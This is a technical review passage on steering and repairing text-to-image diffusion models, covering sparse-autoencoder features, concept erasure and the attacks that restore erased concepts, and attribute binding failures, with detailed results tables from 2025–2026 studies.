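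Their claim that replacement keeps every activation within the model's normal range is also slightly too strong. Each activation is normal by itself, but the combination may not be, as with a patch of sky in the middle of a field. And replacement can't do everything that suppression can. A style usually fills the whole picture, so there may be no unmarked position to copy from, and the method then falls back on random noise.

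The experiments show that large negative multipliers cause damage. They are weaker evidence that the abnormal values cause it, because replacement changes the content of the activations as well as their range. Limiting SAeUron's altered activations to their normal range and counting the artifacts again would help determine whether the range is responsible.

Nudity removal gave a more extreme result. On realistic images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, SAEmnesia's suppression left artifacts in 98% of the pictures, and replacement reduced this to about 40%. Replacement also lowered the number of exposed body parts that the nudity detector found from 47 to 27, but with SAeUron's features it raised the number slightly, from 18 to 21. Evaluations that report a low count from a nudity detector therefore also need to check the images.

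### Adding an attribute with one feature

*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) reported much better results from direct control. The goal was to let a user type "red dress" and have the software find a suitable feature without anyone naming the features beforehand.

Their method collects, for each feature, the 64 image patches that activate it most strongly, each from a different image. SigLIP 2, a model that matches images with text much as CLIP does, turns each patch into a vector, and the weighted average of these vectors represents the feature. The method can pick the feature whose average is closest to the vector for the text "red dress", but that may select a feature for dresses in general. A contrastive search instead subtracts the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress" and looks for the feature closest to the difference.

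Segmentation software outlines the dress in the original image. The method then generates the image again from the same prompt and noise, and changes the activation $h$ at every position inside the outline:

$$h' = h + \rho\,R_t\,u$$

The vector $u$ is the unit vector in the feature's direction, and $R_t$ is the typical length of an activation at step $t$. A strength of $\rho = 0.2$ therefore shifts each activation by a fifth of the typical length at that step.

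Xu and colleagues trained 150 SAEs on two fast diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, varying the layer, the type of SAE and the treatment of its inputs. They then tested 30 of the SAEs on 100 changes in ten settings each, for a total of 1,000 cases. The changes included turning a green dress red, a wooden chair into a metal one and a closed umbrella into an open one. For SANA, the slower model from which SANA-Sprint derives, they reused the SAEs trained on SANA-Sprint.

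For comparison, they built a reference direction using an example of the desired result. They generated an image from a prompt that described the finished edit, then took the difference between the average activations in the target region of that image and the original. The table shows how much each method raised the similarity between the region and the description, and how much it changed the rest of the image. All scores are multiplied by 1,000.

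| Model | Gain, reference direction | Gain, best single feature | Change elsewhere, reference direction | Change elsewhere, best single feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 38.8 | 33.4 | 147 | 166 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 29.0 | 22.6 | 60 | 54–55 |
| SANA | 34.8 | 30.0 | 219 | 242 |

The best single feature achieved 86% of the reference direction's gain on SANA-Sprint and SANA, and 78% on Nitro, even though the reference direction was made specially for the edit. Across all 15 dictionaries for each model, the averages were 79%, 82% and 69%. Rewriting the prompt gave gains of 36 to 39, but it changed the rest of the picture far more than a single feature did, by between 290 and 421.

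For the 86% result, Xu and colleagues tried ten strengths in every case, from 0.05 to 1.5, and kept the one with the highest gain. They used SigLIP 2 to choose the feature, pick the strength and score the result. Even a useless direction would raise the score a little in some of ten attempts, and the comparison doesn't include a random direction to measure this effect. The reference direction had the same ten attempts, so the ratio is fairer than the gains themselves. Still, a user who has to choose one strength in advance should expect a smaller gain.

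Better control also didn't reliably protect the rest of the image. The contrastive search gave larger gains than the direct search for all 15 dictionaries on all three models. On Nitro, it usually also reduced the change outside the target region, but on SANA-Sprint it did so for only eight of the 15 dictionaries, and on SANA for none. In one example, raising the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 brought no further gain and nearly doubled the change outside the target region.

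Xu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Their method picks a feature by what activates it, but the side effects depend on how its direction affects the later layers. They cite Arad and colleagues, who found that steering language models works better when features are chosen by their effects on the output. An accurate description of what activates a feature is therefore a reasonable way to find candidates, but they still have to be tested.

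Dead features also appeared in this study, as they did in Shabalin and colleagues' work on FLUX. One dictionary for an early layer of Nitro explained 99.97% of the variance but used only 1.5% of its 18,432 features, or about 280. In a sample of its features, only 0.5% were active in enough images to be searchable. In D-Scope's steering tests, the dictionaries with the fewest searchable features gave the weakest control, but beyond several thousand, having more did not consistently improve it.

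### When the path between two attributes bends

SAE steering, like most steering, moves an activation along a straight line. In October 2026, Butt, Skierś and colleagues tested in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* whether the attributes themselves lie on such lines. They used the same noise to generate images with five levels of an attribute, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair, and recorded what one block of FLUX.1 added to the activations each time.

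The middle levels were well off the line between the two ends. On a scale where 0 means on the line and 1 means at right angles to it, they scored above 0.4 for every concept and usually above 0.7.

An activation that detects a concept perfectly may not be enough to change it. Suppose straight hair has the activations (0, 0), wavy hair (2, 3) and curly hair (4, 0). The first number alone is enough to detect how curly the hair is. But someone who tries to make straight hair wavy by raising only that number to 2 gets (2, 0), which doesn't correspond to any hair the model normally draws.

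Butt and colleagues replace the line with a curve $g$. Their method, KANSteer, learns a function $e$ that assigns each activation $x$ a position $z = e(x)$ along the curve. To strengthen the attribute by $\alpha$, it computes

$$x' = x + g(z + \alpha) - g(z)$$

If $g$ is a straight line, this is the same as adding a fixed direction. If $g$ bends, the direction of the change depends on where the image already is. In the example, moving along the curve would raise the second number on the way to wavy hair and lower it again on the way to curly.

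With a fixed direction, hair tended to stay straight and then suddenly become curly, whereas with the curve it passed through wavy hair. On the one-step version of FLUX.1, switching from the fixed direction to the curve lowered the FID between steered images and images prompted directly for each level from 47.9 to 28.6. It also raised a score for whether the image had moved in the intended direction from 0.108 to 0.170. Human age was closer to a straight line, so the fixed direction also reached the target, but it handled the intermediate ages less smoothly. When Butt and colleagues fitted both methods to the first three levels and steered to all five, both did worse than before, but the curve was still better.

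This result is evidence against moving a long way along one fixed direction, but it is less clearly evidence against SAEs. The straight-line baseline was a direction fitted to the same images, and Butt and colleagues did not test SAE features. An SAE could have separate features for wavy and curly hair, and switching from one to the other would also follow a bent path. KANSteer needs hundreds of sets of ordered images for each attribute, so it suits someone who already knows which attribute to control.

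### Adding attributes and removing objects

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different tasks. Xu and colleagues mostly changed an attribute of an object while keeping the object in the picture, whereas Cassano and colleagues removed an object that the prompt still requested. Surkov and colleagues had found a similar division on RIEBench, where deleting objects was the only category in which SAE features did worse than neurons. Subtracting the horse direction doesn't add grass where the horse was, and cross-attention in later layers continues to bring in the word "horse". Replacement may work better partly because it supplies something to fill the space.

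Xu and colleagues also tried to remove ten styles, using one feature per style and a version of SAeUron's rule. They chose the dictionary with the strongest suppression among those that left at least 90% of other styles and objects recognisable. Suppression succeeded in 53.8% of images on SANA-Sprint and 44.0% on Nitro, compared with 3.5% and 1.2% when they used a different style's feature. So the features had a specific but incomplete effect, which varied greatly between styles. The mosaic style disappeared from every SANA-Sprint image, while "neon lines" disappeared from only 2.5%.

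Some dictionaries did reach much higher suppression rates. One suppressed the target style in 89% of SANA-Sprint images, but steering with the wrong style's feature also suppressed it in half of them, and only 53% of the other styles remained recognisable, so much of that 89% must have been general damage. The same models had features that detected concepts extremely well. For example, one SANA-Sprint feature ranked a nude image above a non-nude one 98% of the time. In this respect, the results support Cassano and colleagues' distinction between detection and control, even though they come from a study more favourable to steering.

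Intervention strength probably explains another part of the difference. D-Scope's largest shift was 1.5 times an activation's typical length, and its search range went down to 0.05 times. The multipliers tested for object removal went as low as −30 or −40, because weaker ones often left the object in place. Small steps along a direction may work even where the full path is curved, which would make modest attribute changes safer than complete removals.

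Restricting the change to the right region helps but is not enough to prevent artifacts. Cassano and colleagues applied suppression only at positions where the object had been detected, and still got artifacts in 43% of images with the guided SAE and 61% with the SDXL Turbo SAE.

The choice of block also matters. Suppression and replacement each removed only about 14% of objects from SDXL Turbo, so this case is little help in judging which method is better. Cassano and colleagues intervened there in up.0.1, the block that Surkov and colleagues associate with colour, texture and style. A block that mainly affects surfaces is unlikely to be a good place to remove whole objects.

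No study has compared adding and removing the same concepts in one model, with strengths fixed in advance, random directions as a control and people checking for artifacts. Until then, the safest use of a feature depends on the repair. Patch replacement would be a poor way to correct a table's colour, because it would overwrite the table too. A feature for "brown table" as opposed to "blue table", applied weakly and only to the table, is closer to what D-Scope has tested. For an unwanted object, using the features to locate it and replacing those patches looks better than pushing the features far below zero, if the SAE detects the object well. That would not establish whether the object stays away under other prompts.

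## Whether an erased concept is gone

Concept erasure changes a model so that it no longer draws a chosen concept. A model with horses erased, for example, should not draw a horse under any prompt, and it should draw everything else as well as before. Researchers have studied erasure more closely than any other repair to image models, so it is a good test of whether anyone can verify a repair.

Ideally, researchers would compare the edited model with one trained without any images of horses. George and Murata (2026), in *TILDE*, describe the gold standard as a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data. *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024) takes the same view, but its researchers lacked the resources to train such a model. Researchers therefore mostly test an edited model by trying to make the concept come back. Some of these tests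 supply part of the concept, so a horse that reappears doesn't always show that the edit left horses in the model.

### How the edits work

Many methods fine-tune the denoiser, which means training it further towards a new goal. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) describes three examples. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) applies guidance in reverse, Concept Ablation steers the target towards something more generic, and Forget-Me-Not weakens the target's attention maps. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, use a reversed-guidance goal that, in simplified form, is

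$$\epsilon^* = \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t) - \lambda\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t)\big]$$

Here $\epsilon_{\theta_0}$ is the original network, $c$ is the encoded name of the concept and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose the original network predicts 0.30 for one number in its output with the prompt "horse" and 0.20 with no prompt. With $\lambda = 1$, the training target is 0.20 − (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.10. Training brings the edited network's prediction for "horse" close to this value, so the word now pushes the image away from horses.

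Gradient ascent is a cruder method that reverses the goal of ordinary training, changing the weights so that the network gets worse at denoising pictures of the concept. The task-vector method first fine-tunes a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily, then changes the original weights in the opposite direction.

Closed-form edits replace training with a formula. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) calculates new cross-attention weights that make the target's name act like the name of a replacement concept while leaving other words nearly unchanged. Basu and colleagues' edit to the text encoder works on the same principle. One such edit, from *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026), erased 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds on one graphics card.

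### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

After any of these edits, a prompt for a horse may produce a picture of an empty field. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this could happen. In avoidance, the edit redirects the prompt but leaves the model able to draw horses. In destruction, the edit makes images of horses unlikely however generation proceeds. If the model only avoids horses, steering it towards them by some means other than the usual prompt should bring them back. Destruction should resist such attempts, but it is more likely to harm similar concepts.

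Lu and colleagues applied seven edits to Stable Diffusion 1.4, erasing ten objects and three artistic styles one at a time. They then tried to bring each concept back. In two tests, they searched for an input that would restore it, either by learning a new word vector or by altering the prompt. In a third, they added random noise during generation, and in a fourth, they had the edited model finish an image that the original model had begun. The table shows the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the concept. The last column shows the same percentage for concepts they had not erased, where higher is better.

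| Edit | Plain prompts | Learned word vector | Altered prompts | Added noise | Finishing an image | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 21.9 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| ESD, U-Net | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 27.7 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 13.0 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
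| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

With plain prompts, all seven edits seem to have worked. But after UCE, the learned word vector brought the concept back in 71.2% of images, close to the 78% the classifier recognised in the original model's images. Altered prompts were less effective, at 26.8%. Gradient ascent resisted both searches but harmed unrelated concepts much more. The classifier recognised 52.2% of them afterwards, compared with 75.0% after UCE.

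Some of gradient ascent's resistance may come from this general damage, since a model that draws many things badly will also fail to redraw some of the erased concepts. But damage can't be the whole explanation, because the model still drew about half of the unrelated concepts recognisably, while the erased ones almost never returned.

Lu and colleagues also looked at what the models drew in place of an erased concept. As they strengthened gradient ascent or the task-vector edit, the images tended to settle on one nearby alternative. The two ESD edits gave more varied images, much like those the model makes without a prompt. This difference fits the distinction between destruction and avoidance, although they acknowledge that avoidance can also produce consistent replacements.

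Several edits don't fit neatly into either category. STEREO, which searches for inputs that could restore the concept and trains against them, held up well against learned and altered inputs, but the concept still appeared in 21.2% of the images that the original model had begun. The task-vector edit resisted the learned word vector, but when researchers gave the model van Gogh's *Starry Night* with a piece missing, it filled the gap recognisably.

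Both of those tests give the model some information about the erased concept. An image's layout forms early, so a half-finished picture of a church may already contain its outline. The problem is worse in the gap-filling test, because the classifier saw the whole picture, including the parts the researchers had left in place. It recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of cases for every edit, even gradient ascent, so those figures are weak evidence of what any edit removed. A learned word vector can also carry information about the concept, because the search for the vector uses pictures of the concept.

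Added noise contains nothing about the concept, so the 21.9% for UCE and 30.7% for the cross-attention version of ESD are better evidence that these edits left some knowledge of the concept in the model. But the researchers kept the attempt, out of many, that most resembled the target, so a single attempt would succeed less often.

### Restoring a concept through activations

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, examined the edited models' internal activations. Their method, SAE-Audit, uses a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model to find features that respond less to a concept after erasure. It then builds a direction from the original model's values for those features and adds it to the edited model's activations. The prompts, starting noises and edited weights stay the same. For comparison, they repeat the test with a direction built from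 randomly chosen features.

The study covered six erasure methods and 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, or 78 pairs. Eleven pairs were excluded because they had too few cases in which the original model drew the concept and the edited model did not. In the other 67, a concept counted as recovered if a detector found it in at least 20 percentage points more images than with the random direction and the detector's scores were significantly higher.

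They ran each audit under two rules for choosing where in the network to intervene. The audits recovered the concept in 22 pairs under the first rule, 37 under the second, and 40 under at least one of the two. The last two columns of the table give the average share of images in which the detector found the concept under the second rule.

| Kind of concept | Pairs tested | Recovered under either rule | Audit's direction (%) | Random direction (%) |
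|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 23 | 21 | 68 | 4 |
| Nudity | 5 | 5 | 66 | 5 |
| Artistic styles | 19 | 5 | 24 | 1 |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 20 | 9 | 17 | 1 |

For objects and nudity, 26 of the 28 pairs met the criterion, compared with 14 of the 39 for styles and copyrighted content. The lower share doesn't show that the edits usually destroyed the styles, because a failure to recover a concept may reflect a poor choice of direction. A simpler direction that didn't rely on an SAE restored styles in 37% of images on average, compared with 24% for the audit's own direction.

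The successes also call for some caution. Shi and colleagues describe these results as exploratory because they made some design choices after seeing test results and reused test scenes for the second rule. Counting a pair as recovered if either rule worked also favours recovery. Detectors can misjudge ordinary images, and here they can also count fragments of an object as a success. Some outputs contained cat fur without a cat, and in several recovered bicycle cases, repeated bicycle frames displaced the requested person. By an automatic similarity measure, 31 of the 40 recovered pairs also kept the scene.

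To get a fairer estimate, Shi and colleagues fixed the method in advance and generated new images. In one test, UCE had erased cats. In another, a different closed-form edit had erased the English springer, a breed of dog, from FLUX.1-schnell. Three people also judged a sample of the cat images, and the last column counts those that showed both a recognisable cat and the requested scene.

| Condition | Cats, detector (of 48) | Springers on FLUX, detector (of 48) | Cats, human judges (of 20) |
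|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21 | 26 | 16 |
| Erased model | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Erased model, random direction | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Erased model, audit's direction | 7 | 11 | 10 |

The cat result is real but much weaker than in the exploratory results for the same concept and edit. The detector found cats in 7 of 48 images, or about 15%, compared with 76% earlier. This falls short of the researchers' 20-point criterion. The human judgments are more favourable and suggest that the effect isn't just detector error, but they cover only 20 images per condition. On FLUX, the difference between 11 and 8 images is too small to conclude much from, especially since the random direction also raised the count slightly.

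When the researchers chose features by SAeUron's rule instead of their own, the cat count rose to 21 of 48, equal to the original model's. Changing the selection rule can therefore reveal a concept that the audit mostly missed, so it is risky to treat a negative audit as proof of removal.

### What the audit itself supplies

Even a perfect recovery rate would not show how much information about cats remains in the edited model, because the direction comes from the original model and may bring some of that information with it. Shi and colleagues tested this by adding a direction for cats while prompting an edited model for dogs. Cats appeared in 29 of 40 images, compared with 3 for a random direction, and only 20 images still contained a recognisable dog. The direction can evidently produce a cat without a prompt for one, much as forcing up activation C in the toy layer produced a blue pizza.

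Still, the edited model must contribute something, because a single direction, the same across the whole image, can hardly specify where a cat's ears and paws should go. The model's later layers have to turn that direction into a picture, and random directions almost never produced a cat. This suggests that some of the machinery for drawing cats survived the edit, though the layers might instead assemble a cat from parts they use for other animals.

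That would be unsurprising for five of the six methods, which changed only the cross-attention layers, since much of the drawing happens in other layers. The sixth, a version of ESD that changed only layers outside cross-attention, was harder to reverse. The first rule recovered none of the concepts it had erased, and the second recovered five.

Shi and colleagues do not establish how much information remained after the edits. One way to find out would be to add the same direction to a model trained without any pictures of cats. If that model also drew cats, the direction would be supplying most of the information needed to draw them. Researchers rarely have such a retrained model, though training a small one on a limited set of objects might be practical.

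### Training on something else

Fine-tuning an edited model on unrelated pictures avoids this difficulty. If someone erases guns from a model and then trains it on pictures of a dog, any guns that return must come from information that was still in the model. The return of erased concepts is also a practical concern, because people who download open models often fine-tune them to draw a particular pet, person or product.

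Li and colleagues used seven methods to erase guns, nudity and van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5. They then adapted the edited models to draw a particular dog, using three common customisation techniques. The table gives results for one technique. Each entry shows the share of images with the erased concept under ordinary prompts, before and after customisation.

| Erasure method | Gun (%) | Nudity (%) | Van Gogh's style (%) |
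|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2 → 24 | 44 → 50 | 2 → 8 |
| UCE | 8 → 10 | 28 → 54 | 2 → 2 |
| Co-Erasing | 0 → 14 | 2 → 30 | 2 → 8 |
| ResAlign | 4 → 8 | 12 → 14 | 8 → 10 |
| SHACE | 0 → 6 | 2 → 6 | 0 → 4 |

The rise from 2% to 24% for guns after ESD is good evidence that the edit suppressed some knowledge without destroying it. UCE held up well for guns but badly for nudity, so a test on one concept doesn't reliably predict the result for another. The nudity figures are also hard to interpret because the detector counted exposed feet, armpits and bellies as failures. A rise could partly mean that the model drew more sandals or short tops.

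An edit can also fail on prompts that don't mention its target. In an example from *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), researchers erased cars from a model and then fine-tuned it. When they then asked for an aeroplane, the model produced a car. A check that used only prompts about cars would have missed this.

Li and colleagues designed their own method, SHACE, to make erasure last. They found that some attention heads change little during ordinary fine-tuning, and that after customisation these heads' outputs were closer to the original model's than other heads' outputs were. They reasoned that an edit stored in such heads is likely to be undone, so SHACE leaves the 30 most stable heads unchanged and edits the rest.

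Their comparison supports leaving some heads alone. With the same erasure goal but without this protection, guns returned in 34% of images after customisation, compared with 6% for SHACE. The evidence that the protected heads have to be stable is weaker, since guns returned in only 4% of images when the researchers protected 30 random heads or the 30 least stable. Against deliberately altered prompts, SHACE had the lowest rate after customisation (16%, compared with 42% for random heads and 38% for the least stable), but most of that advantage existed before customisation. Perhaps restricting where the edit can go makes it last, whichever heads the researchers protect.

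Li and colleagues don't claim to prevent someone from deliberately training the concept back in. No test of what remains in the model could rule this out, because even a model that had never been trained on images of guns could presumably learn to generate them from enough examples.

### Guarantees instead of attacks

Passing any number of these tests doesn't prove that a concept is gone. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes a stronger check. It defines a region of text vectors, with a fixed maximum size, around the concept's usual vector. A certificate is an upper bound $B$ on the probability that the concept reappears when the model receives vectors from that region.

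If $B$ were 0.01 for horses, at most one image in a hundred should contain a horse, on average over the chosen distribution of vectors. This is more informative than a list of failed attacks, but the average could be low even if horses appear often in a small part of the region, and an attacker would look for that part. The definition also assumes a perfect judge of whether an image contains a horse. It covers only changes to the text vector of one fixed model, not interventions on activations or later fine-tuning.

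How much this matters depends on who has the model. A company that runs it on its own servers controls the weights and activations, so its main concern is what users can produce through prompts. A developer who publishes the weights also has to consider what happens after others train the model further.

### Damage to related concepts

A model also has to remain useful after a concept is erased. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports one comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in which SAeUron erased its targets completely, but the average score for how well images matched their prompts fell from 25.75 to 14.07. CeFlune, the method the paper introduces, erased slightly less (96.8%) and kept the score at 24.57.

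*To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) combines robustness and image quality in one score using a harmonic mean, which penalises a method that achieves robustness by ruining the images. A method with 0.9 for robustness and 0.1 for quality would get 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5. But a general measure of quality may still miss harm to a few concepts close to the target.

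*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested for such harm with 5,056 prompts covering 79 everyday objects in 11 broad categories, alone and with various sizes, colours and materials. Six erasure methods applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4 lowered the share of images showing the target concepts from about 92% to between 23% and 35%. But the share showing concepts meant to be kept also fell, from about 92% to between 53% and 67%. The losses were greatest for concepts most like the target. In the case the paper illustrates, erasing "blue couch" with any of the methods also left the model unable to produce a blue chair.

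The edits were also too narrow in other ways. Models that no longer drew a bird when asked for one still did so when asked for a red bird. After a broad category was erased, models could usually still draw its members. When the researchers erased "vehicle", prompts for particular vehicles still produced one in 92% to 95% of images, compared with 96% before. The edits worked best on "indoor", but even there the figure fell only from 86% to around 60%.

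Whether this is a failure depends on what the person wanted to remove. Saha and colleagues assume that erasing "vehicle" should also erase cars and bicycles, which seems reasonable. Other cases are harder. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing van Gogh's style should also remove Edvard Munch's, and they think current methods lack such precise control. Someone checking an erasure therefore has to decide in advance which related concepts should also go.

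Saha and colleagues removed an object more effectively by erasing its variants one after another, such as a red couch and then a large couch, than by erasing them all at once. They don't report whether this also harmed other objects more.

Erasure can make the fault in the pizza example more common. Saha and colleagues used prompts that gave an attribute to the erased object and also named a second object, such as a blue couch and a potted plant. In the original model, the second object took on the attribute in about 35% of images. After erasure, this rose to 52–61%, depending on the method. In one case, the model stopped drawing a wooden bench and instead made the bird in the same prompt wooden. The attention maps for "wooden" had shifted from the bench to the bird. A likely reason is that the edit removes the bench but leaves "wooden" in the prompt, where it can still affect whatever else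 the model draws.

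## Tracing and repairing wrongly combined objects and attributes

Suppose Stable Diffusion receives the prompt "a studio photo of a blue pizza" and draws a red one. The model can draw both pizzas and blue things but fails to combine them, which researchers call a binding failure. A successful repair has to turn the pizza blue and keep it looking like a pizza. This makes success harder to fake than in concept erasure, where a ruined picture can count.

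### How often current models make this mistake

Much of the research on binding failures used models from 2022 to 2024, so its failure rates are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. GenEval's six tasks include colour attribution, which means giving each of several objects its own colour (*Normalizing Trajectory Models*, 2026). Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) report in *GenOlympiad* that overall GenEval scores have risen from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90. *VisionDirector* (2025) reached 0.94 by having Qwen-Image redo its pictures in up to six rounds. *EPIC* (2026) scored 90.0%, and when GPT-5.5 re-examined images that GenEval's judge had failed, it found some of them correct. This is consistent with the drift in GenEval that Kamath and colleagues had measured. Their harder replacement, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts that each combine three to ten elements (*UniEvo-VL*, 2026).

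Hu and colleagues wrote 801 prompts meant to be as hard as possible, such as one for 23 dice whose faces add up to 131. The best image model they tested, Google's Nano Banana Pro, met every requirement in 23.9% of the tasks that the automatic judge could score. On prompts that contradict common sense, such as a football team celebrating its own defeat, it scored 27.8%. The open-weight FLUX.2 dev scored 3.5% overall. A leading model would probably draw a single blue pizza correctly, since that is far easier than these prompts. Binding failures remain common in the older open models whose internals researchers can inspect, and in prompts with many requirements.

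Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026) argue in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* that the requirements in a prompt interfere with one another. If a model met each of three requirements in 70% of images and its failures were independent, it would meet all three in 34% of images (0.7³). In their illustration, interference lowers this to about 20%. They conclude that larger models of the same kind can't close the gap. Their survey rests largely on older systems such as DALL-E 3, and the rise in GenEval scores is evidence against the strongest form of their conclusion, but the GenOlympiad results show that the gap is still wide on hard prompts.

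### Where the blue could get lost

Binding errors may start in the text encoder. CLIP can usually match a caption to its image from words such as "blue" and "pizza" without recording which word describes which object. *TIE* (2026) links binding failures to two signals inside the encoder, one for concepts that go missing and one for how strongly an attribute is attached to its object. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) reports that GenEval scores kept rising with larger encoders, but those models were only partly trained, and a larger encoder could help for reasons unrelated to binding.

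The denoiser could also combine objects and attributes wrongly even when the text encoding is correct. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested how much the denoiser relies on the encoder to link words. For the prompt "a red cube", they replaced the vector for "red" with an average of its vectors from unrelated sentences with "red" in the same position. The average keeps the word's meaning and position but contains no information about the cube.

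Removing the context made the images from diffusion transformers only slightly worse. For most combinations of model and prompt set, a vision-language model judged the image from the averaged vectors to be at least as good as the ordinary image in 65% or more of comparisons, while the ordinary image was at least as good in 70% to 90%. On long, detailed prompts, the image from the averaged vectors was at least as good in only 42% to 57% of comparisons. Stable Diffusion 3 and two FLUX models could distinguish a white box on a black box from a black box on a white one using only the words and their order.

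The U-Nets failed almost completely, with success rates of 4% for SDXL and 0.2% for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Rates this low suggest that the averaged vectors were unusable as inputs, which is a bigger problem than mixed-up colours. In a fairer comparison, a transformer and a U-Net with the same encoder had success rates of 68% and 26%. The likely cause of a red pizza therefore depends on the model. In a U-Net, an encoder error may be decisive, whereas a transformer does much of the combining itself and can introduce errors at that stage.

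Training may also contribute to the problem, which is compatible with both of the other explanations. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026) mentions earlier work that attributes the problem to incomplete captions. If the caption for an image of a blue pizza mentions only a pizza, that example doesn't train the model to connect the two words.

The best place to correct a fault may also differ from where it begins. *CCG Diffusion* (2026) compares several ways to improve binding. Edits to attention tended to help more in Stable Diffusion, while edits to the encoder's input helped more in Sana, whose encoder is a language model. For colour, rewriting the input helped Stable Diffusion only about a third as much as it helped Sana. Stable Diffusion's encoder, CLIP, may be too weak to use the clearer wording, in which case the correction has to come later.

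### A warning sign in the text encoder

Wu and Summa (2026) studied this difference in *Where to Look Is Not How to Fix*. They wrote 216 pairs of prompts with the same object and setting but a common attribute in one prompt and a rare one in the other, such as "a studio photo of a green pear" and "a studio photo of a blue pear".

Their test for trouble asks whether the encoder's vector for the whole prompt is predictable from its vectors for the parts. They fitted simple formulas that combine the vectors for the attribute ("blue"), the object ("pear") and the context ("a studio photo") into a prediction $\hat{h}$, using only the common prompts. The residual is the relative size of the error:

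$$R = \frac{\|h - \hat{h}\|}{\|h\|}$$

Here $h$ is the encoder's actual vector for the whole prompt. Wu and Summa also add a tiny number to the denominator to prevent division by zero. The text-only Compositional Stress Index averages the residuals from two such formulas, a linear one and one that also lets the attribute and object interact:

$$\text{CSI}_{\text{text}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(R_{\text{lin}}) + z(R_{\text{bilin}})\big)$$

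The function $z$ subtracts the median residual of the common prompts and divides by their typical deviation from that median. Suppose the median is 0.05 and the typical deviation is 0.02 for both formulas. If "a blue pizza" has residuals of 0.15 and 0.13, the two $z$ values are 5 and 4, and the index is 4.5.

Wu and Summa used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well the index separates rare prompts from common ones. This area is the chance that a random rare prompt scores higher than a random common one, so guessing gives 0.5. The index scored 1.0 on the encoders of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL and on one of the encoders of Stable Diffusion 3.

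The test's design partly explains the perfect score. Wu and Summa chose the second prompt in each pair because its attribute was rare, and word frequency alone scores 0.79. They also fitted the formulas only to common prompts, which favours low residuals for those prompts. The gap persisted among 140 more closely matched pairs, so the index measures something besides frequency, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out every effect of the wording.

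For debugging, it matters more whether the index predicts bad images. The vision-language model BLIP checked whether images had the requested attributes, producing 4,320 labels. The index predicted attribute failures with an area under the curve of 0.89. If rare prompts fail more often, this result could again come partly from separating rare prompts from common ones. Within the rare prompts, the rank correlation between the index and the failure rate was 0.68, which is better evidence that the index orders prompts by difficulty.

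Wu and Summa report the 0.89 for a combined index that also uses measurements of attention, so it doesn't establish that the encoder's vectors alone predict failure. They warn against crediting such results to the text-only version. Even a good prediction wouldn't show that the encoder causes the failure. If the training data contained few blue pizzas, the encoder might represent "blue pizza" unusually and the denoiser might draw it badly, without the first problem causing the second.

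### Better embeddings, worse colours

Wu and Summa then tested whether reducing the residual would repair the images. They trained adapters, small networks that adjust the encoder's output, to make the vectors of rare prompts fit the pattern of common ones. An adapter for the whole prompt lowered the residual by 0.100, and one that adjusted each word's vector lowered it by 0.184.

They scored the images by colour hit rate, the share of pixels in the object's region that are close to the requested colour. On the seven prompts that they could score for each adapter, the rate didn't change. In larger runs with 52 prompts, the whole-prompt adapters didn't improve the colours significantly, and the word-by-word adapters made them worse.

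On a separate set of six prompts, with five starting noises each, an edit to the denoiser's cross-attention raised the colour hit rate by 0.0272, so about 3 more pixels in every 100 had the right colour. The word-by-word adapter lowered the rate by 0.0680 on the same prompts. With the edit, the rate rose on all six prompts. The probability of six changes in the same direction by chance is 2/64, or 0.031, the lowest value possible with six prompts. The edit probably had an effect, but one too small to count as a repair.

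The adapters' failure is the more useful result because it is good evidence that making the vectors look normal by this measure doesn't correct the colour. Other changes to the encoder's output might still work. Wu and Summa point to an earlier method, WiCLP, which improved binding by training its changes to the embeddings on the denoising task.

### Which part of the denoiser to edit

Wu and Summa applied three kinds of edit to one stage of the U-Net at a time to find where an attention edit works best. The table shows the average change in colour hit rate across 52 prompts for the deepest shrinking stage with cross-attention and the first enlarging stage with cross-attention.

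| Edit to cross-attention | SDXL, shrinking | SDXL, enlarging | SD 1.5, shrinking | SD 1.5, enlarging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the attribute word | −0.0013 | +0.0061 | +0.0021 | +0.0084 |
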